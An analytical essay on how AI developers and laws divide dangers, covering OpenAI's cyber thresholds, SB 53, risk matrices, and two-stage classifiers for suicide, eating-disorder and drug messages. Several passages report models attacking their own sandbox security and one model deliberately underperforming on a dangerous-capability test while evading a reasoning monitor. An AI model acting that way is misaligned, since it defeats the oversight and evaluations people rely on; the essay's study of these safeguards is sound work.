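It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard, because some work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model came this far, but on 18 August the update was still only a plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting began after Astra had approached the threshold. The security requirements OpenAI introduced in August could count as the missing standard, but the company wrote them while waiting to release the model, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

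### One cyber level, two dangers

Even a threshold for a single subject can combine different dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack a bank, or Astra might break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI lists both as ways a Critical cyber model could cause severe harm, but they need different safeguards. Refusals and account checks work against the criminal, while a model that exceeds its instructions calls for isolation, monitoring and better training.

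OpenAI therefore measured the two dangers separately. When attackers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra did better on both measures, but a model could easily improve on one and get worse on the other, and a single cyber safety score would hide that.

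The Hugging Face break-in involved no malicious user, and OpenAI hadn't rated any of the models behind it Critical. OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure how well a model can hack, but the break-in also depended on what the models chose to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. A lower threshold alone wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI already required protection against misaligned models at High before large-scale internal use, but its monitoring didn't yet cover every training and testing run that used tools.

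Safeguards for one danger also affect people who have nothing to do with it. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might stop long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

### Laws that count deaths and dollars

Legislators have to decide which dangers a law covers, and two American states do it with numbers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a leading AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

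- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced these figures with California's.

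A cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody is therefore in the same legal category as an engineered pandemic. Grouping them causes few problems, because the laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't prescribe the same safeguard for every danger, so a company can comply while setting a separate threshold for each one.

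The single-incident requirement matters more. Suppose a chatbot's bad answers about drugs contributed to 200 deaths in 200 different homes. The danger wouldn't count as catastrophic under SB 53, because no single incident would come near the law's threshold of 50 deaths. Other laws can deal with such deaths, and a law about catastrophes needs some limit. But a developer that worked only on risks the law defines as catastrophic would neglect most of the harms that chatbots can do to people with eating disorders or drug problems.

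Companies have moved away from a common number too. In 2023 Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic now uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic" and gives existential threats as an example.

### Why unlike risks get the same rating

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines a similar problem. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, with each square rated low, medium or high, for example. Companies and governments use these grids to decide which risks to deal with first. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth.

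One reason is that each square covers a wide range. OpenAI's category of severe harm is also broad. It includes both an attack that would kill 5,000 people and one that would kill 5 million, though the second is a thousand times worse.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. A risk that is low on both scales gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on only one gets a medium rating.

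| | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| Risk B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Risk A does four times as much harm on average but gets the lower rating. Cox found that when more likely risks tend to be milder, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. AI misuse probably follows this pattern, since scams are common and engineered pandemics have not happened. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes might still deal with Risk B first, but they should make that choice openly rather than let it result from the width of the matrix's squares.

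Unlike risk matrices, capability thresholds measure only what a model can do, not how often anyone will try it. But their labels can still lead readers to assume wrongly that two dangers are equal because they share a label. In biology, High means that a model can help novices make known weapons, while in self-improvement it means that the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant. OpenAI has different safeguards for the two, which suggests that it doesn't consider them equally dangerous.

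### Is a single level harder to evade?

A single level with a fixed list of safeguards is easy to audit. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, an inspector could have checked each ASL-3 measure. The current policy relies on arguments, which only experts can judge. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that no well-established organisations exist to review such arguments. The loss of easy auditing is real, but it comes from giving up the lists, not from separating the dangers. A separate checklist for each danger would take an inspector longer, but it would be just as easy to check.

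Combinations of abilities are a harder problem. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for biology, hacking and autonomy, yet be more dangerous than a model that barely crosses one of them. Anthropic's original ASL-3 might have missed it, because any one ability could trigger that level, but at least one had to be high enough. Catching it would take a measure of overall ability or a rule about particular combinations. OpenAI does consider one combination, warning that a model able to hack and to work alone for long periods could get past the monitoring that protects against every other danger.

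Separate thresholds can also all fail together if a model deliberately does badly on the tests. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra didn't hide its mistakes when OpenAI mentioned the monitoring without telling it to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show that it tends to hide them, only that it can. That is still a good reason to apply some protections to every very capable model, whatever it scores on tests of particular dangers.

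A company can weaken a single safety level without changing its name. Supporters of a single level might argue that several thresholds are easier to evade, because a company can redefine one of them or claim that a new danger falls outside them all. But in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it weakened the standard by deciding that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It argued, plausibly, that weapons misuse was more likely to come from users who got past the safeguards than from stolen weights.

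A broad trigger did work well when a narrow threshold became difficult to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report, covering only the risk of sabotage, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The company could therefore examine that risk without first settling the argument about the threshold.

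## How can a system separate harms without leaving gaps?

A system can separate harms without leaving gaps if it first picks out every message that might be serious, then works out which harm is involved, and gives a safe reply when it can't tell. Developers can choose from four main designs and often combine them.

### One classifier with several labels

The simplest design gives each harm its own label. The classifier scores each message on every label, so a message about vodka and skipped meals can score high for both alcohol misuse and disordered eating. The developer sets a threshold for each label and decides what happens when a score exceeds it. OpenAI's moderation tool works this way, though its self-harm labels merge eating disorders with suicide.

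*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter whose settings can change with every request. The developer chooses which categories to check and sets the sensitivity anywhere from 0 to 1, so a school's homework helper and a clinic's chatbot could use the same filter with different settings. But the developer can only turn on categories that the filter already has.

A system with separate labels can miss a message that partly fits several of them. Suppose a classifier scores a message 0.4 for suicide, 0.4 for an eating disorder and 0.4 for alcohol, and the threshold for each label is 0.5. No score reaches the threshold, so the chatbot answers as if nothing were wrong. If the scores are true probabilities and the three problems are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

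### A general detector, then a specific one

A two-stage design avoids leaving gaps by first checking only whether something may be wrong, then identifying what it is. Treating different harms as one category does little damage in the first stage, because that stage doesn't determine the reply.

OpenAI uses this design for self-harm and biology, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss very little, pick out the relevant content. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then compares the chatbot's output with a detailed list of subcategories to determine how the system should respond.

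Using a slow check only on messages that a fast check flags can save a lot of compute. If the slow check uses 50 times as much compute as the fast one, and the fast one sends it 4% of messages, the average per message is 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 3 units instead of 50. However, the slow check can't catch harmful messages that the fast one lets through as harmless.

### The Verily filter

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a two-stage filter built by the health technology company Verily. The first stage decides whether a message shows a mental health crisis. The second gives it one or more of eight labels: suicide, self-harm, eating disorder behaviour, substance misuse, psychosis, abuse, neglect and violence towards others. Verily also paid for the study, and eight of the nine researchers work for the company and own shares in it.

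The main test used 1,800 messages written by language models. Half showed a crisis, and the rest were ordinary health messages about things like appointments, insurance and diet. Verily's filter caught 891 of the 900 crisis messages and raised seven false alarms. The researchers gave the same messages to OpenAI's moderation tool and a filter from NVIDIA.

| Messages caught | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
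|---|---|---|---|
| All crises | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Suicide | 94.4% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.9% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| Substance misuse | 94.2% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Eating disorder behaviour | 88.0% | 27.2% | 58.4% |

In the lower four rows, Verily's filter had to give the right label, while any flag counted as correct for the other two systems. Of these four harms, all three systems did worst on eating disorders. OpenAI's definition of self-harm explicitly includes eating disorders, yet its tool flagged 27% of messages about them, compared with 70% of messages about self-harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the researchers used the tool's built-in flag and a developer could set a lower cut-off on its scores. OpenAI's tool also raised only one false alarm, while NVIDIA's filter raised 220.

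The first stage of Verily's filter missed nine crisis messages. Five of them concerned eating disorders, based on a comparison of the second stage's results with those for the whole filter. The second stage failed to label ten more eating disorder messages, so the filter missed 15 of about 125. The study's abstract gives 91.7% as the lowest detection rate for any harm, but that counts only messages that reached the second stage. The lowest rate for the whole filter is 88.0%.

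A message with the wrong label still counts as a crisis, so the person gets some help, though possibly the wrong kind. About one in ten messages that reached the second stage had at least one wrong or missing label.

These messages were probably easier than real ones. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the harmless topics did not include ordinary sadness or recovery from an eating disorder. Verily also seems to have used the same messages while developing the filter, judging by the researchers' wording. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, the filter still caught 98.2% of crises, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. If 2% of all messages showed a crisis, about 72% of its flags would be correct at the 0.8% rate and 12% at the 14.1% rate. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people need to review the alerts.

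### A separate policy for each harm

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy. The developer supplies the policy and the content together, and the model reasons about them before giving a verdict. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, and the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes.

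Written policies make it much easier to treat harms differently. A developer could write one policy that counts calorie targets as harmful to someone with an eating disorder, and another that permits warnings about drug combinations. OpenAI recommends written policies for harms that are new or subtle, or that have too few examples to train a good classifier. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. This suggests using trained classifiers for common harms and written policies for rare ones.

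Classifying a text correctly under several policies at once is difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that counted a model's answer as correct only if it classified the text correctly under every policy. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model, reached 52.2%.

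Those figures may make the models look worse than they are. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 92.6% of single verdicts right would get all the verdicts right only 46% of the time with ten policies. With three policies, a score of 46% would mean that 77% of single verdicts were right. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or a result for one policy at a time on the same test, so the results can't show whether adding a policy makes a model worse at applying the others.

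Reasoning makes safety filters slower and more expensive to run. *LPG* (2026) reports that filters that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower than the alternatives, and proposes a way to compress the reasoning. In some of its 2025 launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. The gain in accuracy can be modest. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models did 3–4% better than others on tests with custom policies, and limiting them to one sentence of reasoning made them do worse on those tests.

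Ready-made policies can leave gaps too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard. One covers harmful body ideals and behaviours separately from dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, but none is specifically about suicide or self-injury. OpenAI calls the set a starting point, but a developer who installed all six could easily think the main dangers to teenagers were covered.

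### Fitting the answer to the harm

The fourth design changes how the chatbot itself answers. Older safety training taught models to either comply with a request or refuse it. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training, which evaluates the answer instead of the request. This training penalises answers that break a safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. It rewards safe answers for being helpful, including partial answers and refusals that offer a useful alternative.

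This approach suits questions whose purpose is unclear, such as how to lose weight quickly. An answer without calorie targets does little harm to someone with anorexia and is still of some use to others, so the system doesn't have to determine who is asking before it answers.

The training still depends on a policy that describes what makes an answer dangerous for each harm. If the policy on self-harm omits weight targets, training won't discourage them. In the comparison by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse on eating disorders and drugs than on suicide and self-harm. This shows that a model with safe-completion training can protect people better from some harms than from others, though the study did not isolate the effect of that training.

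### How British law divides the same harms

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harmful content on suicide, deliberate self-injury and eating disorders separately, but applies most of the same rules to all three. Each definition covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for the behaviour, and all three kinds belong to the most serious class of content harmful to children. Services that children are likely to use have to assess the risk of each kind separately.

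*Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), published by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explains what each definition covers. Its details follow the clinical differences fairly closely. For example, a list of weights or calorie counts can be harmful in the context of an eating disorder, even in a post about recovery, while posts about religious fasting are not eating disorder content.

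For all three, a social media service has the same basic duty to use proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from seeing such content. Content that encourages people to take harmful substances belongs to a lower class, for which the service must protect only the age groups it judges to be at risk.

Most of the recommended measures also treat the three alike. Ofcom's *Codes at a glance* (2025) lists them together in the measures on blocking other users, disabling comments and declining invitations to group chats. Under another measure, a service that can tell when a child searches for suicide, self-harm or eating disorder content should direct the child to support. That measure doesn't list harmful substances, so it doesn't cover a child who searches for ways to get high.

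The rules for adults differ more because they depend on what is illegal. Intentionally encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime, but eating disorder content is illegal only if it amounts to encouraging serious self-harm. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025), search engines were to show crisis information for searches about suicide under the code on illegal content, while the children's code also covered searches about self-harm and eating disorders.

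In June 2026 Ofcom decided that services should assess illegal suicide and self-harm content together and give the pair a single risk level (*Illegal Harms updates*, 2026). Ofcom reasoned that the same features of a service make both harms more likely and that the same measures reduce both. Its guidance on judging individual posts keeps the two definitions separate. Computer Weekly reported that the related changes to the codes needed Parliament's approval and would come into force in autumn 2026.

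Ofcom applied the same reasoning to reject another proposal to combine harms. LinkedIn wanted cyberflashing, which means sending someone unwanted sexual images, to count as a form of harassment. Ofcom kept the two separate because different features of a service make each more likely.

Several charities and campaign groups supported merging suicide and self-harm into one category but worried about losing the distinctions between them. Cetatea Viitorului recommended a single category with separate detectors and interventions. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, warned that unclear guidance could lead services to remove posts about recovery or safer ways of coping. Ofcom accepts in its guidance that removing such posts can make people feel more isolated. It also says that someone who posts a method to make self-harm less dangerous may not intend to encourage self-harm.

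A small service at risk of two or more kinds of harm has extra duties, such as training its staff. Because suicide and self-harm content are merged into one category, a forum at risk of only those two counts as having one risk and avoids the extra duties. Ofcom replied that few services are in this position and that separate categories would make compliance more complex for everyone else. That trade-off is reasonable, though forums devoted to self-harm are among the places where extra duties might matter most.

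These rules mainly concern posts and search results. Ofcom's measures apply to AI services only where the Act covers them, and it may not cover a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content.

### What it costs to divide harms finely

People find broad labels easier to agree on. The two clinicians who labelled Verily's messages agreed almost perfectly on whether each one showed a crisis (0.99, where 1 is perfect). The study gives no agreement figure for the eight harms. If two clinicians agreed 95% of the time on each of eight labels, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all eight for only 66% of messages. The broad label can cause disagreement too, since clinicians who checked the 794 messages in NVIDIA's dataset changed about 7% of the original labels.

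Each division also leaves fewer examples per harm, so the results are less certain. Verily's 88.0% for eating disorders has a plausible range of 81% to 93%, while its 99.0% for all crises has a range of 98.1% to 99.5%. Separate labels for anorexia, bulimia and binge eating would leave perhaps 40 messages for each, enough to detect only large differences.

A system that gives each message only one label can't record every problem in a message that has several. The second stage of Verily's filter can assign multiple labels, and its test included 100 messages that combined problems. The published results don't report those messages separately, so a reader can't tell whether the filter found every problem in a message or just one.

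Writing a separate reply for every combination of harms is impractical, because four harms can occur in 15 combinations and eight harms in 255. A practical system needs a short set of instructions for each harm and a general rule for combining them, such as addressing the most urgent danger first and leaving out anything that would be unsafe if any of the likely harms were present.

### One ambiguous message

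Suppose a woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot: "I can't keep doing this. Nothing but coffee and wine since Monday and I still feel disgusting." She might have an eating disorder, depend on alcohol, be suicidal or have had a terrible week. The scores and thresholds below are invented.

1. **General detector.** The first stage gives the message 0.70 for possible danger. Its threshold is only 0.05, because a false alarm at this point costs little more than a second check.
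2. **Specific labels.** The second stage gives 0.50 for an eating disorder, 0.45 for alcohol, 0.15 for suicide and 0.05 for self-injury.
3. **Decision.** Each harm has two thresholds. Above 0.80, the system uses the reply designed for that harm. Above a lower threshold, it asks about the harm. The lower threshold is 0.05 for suicide, because missing it could be fatal within hours, and 0.20 for the others.
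4. **Fallback.** No score reaches 0.80, but three are high enough to ask about. The chatbot says that the week sounds awful and asks whether she is thinking about suicide, how much she normally drinks, and whether she has felt faint or shaky. It tells her to call an ambulance if she becomes confused, collapses or has a seizure.

The last instruction matters whatever the cause. Drinking without eating can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the resulting confusion can look like drunkenness. Until the chatbot knows more, it doesn't give figures for food or weight, praise her self-control, or tell her to stop drinking abruptly.

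If she answers that she drinks every day and her hands shake in the morning, the alcohol score rises above 0.80, and the chatbot explains why she needs medical help before she stops drinking. If she says that she can't bear to eat until she has lost more weight, the chatbot encourages her to see a doctor or an eating disorder service soon. If she is suicidal, the chatbot addresses that first, but the limits on food figures and on advice to stop drinking still apply.

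She may instead write "forget it, just give me a 500-calorie plan". The system should still take her earlier messages into account. The chatbot should decline to give the plan, briefly explain why, and suggest a doctor, who can help with both the eating and the drinking. It should also give a crisis line, since she never answered the question about suicide. Two rounds of questions are probably enough before it offers these options, because more would feel like an interrogation.

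The same fallback should apply if the second stage fails or takes too long. Otherwise a technical fault would send her message to the chatbot as an ordinary request.

A system that picked the highest score would have sent the eating disorder reply and left out the danger of sudden withdrawal. One that required a score of 0.80 before acting would have missed all three possible problems. The two-stage design still depends on sensible thresholds and on her willingness to answer. Verily's test used single messages with no follow-up, so it can't show how well this part works.

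### What developers should publish

Developers should publish the number of test cases, misses and false alarms for each harm alongside any total. Nelson and colleagues did this, so readers can see that a filter with a 99% detection rate missed about one in eight messages about eating disorders. They also estimated how many alerts would be correct when crises are rare, which is a better guide to everyday use than a test in which half the messages are crises.

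Developers should report figures for the whole system, since an accurate second stage can't help a person whom the first stage misses. They should report mixed cases separately. They should also report how often the fallback runs and whether the final replies suited the harm, because a correct label can still lead to a bad answer.

The table should list harms that nobody tested and mark them as untested. OpenAI tested how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot, a use it advises against, and published separate results for 11 categories on its harder test. Self-harm has two rows, but eating disorders and drug use have none. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI left those harms out of the test or counted them under another heading.

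Publishing error rates could show people where a filter is weak. That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompts that got past it, especially for weapons and cyberattacks, but not the error rate for eating disorders, which a clinic needs before deciding whether to let its patients use the chatbot.
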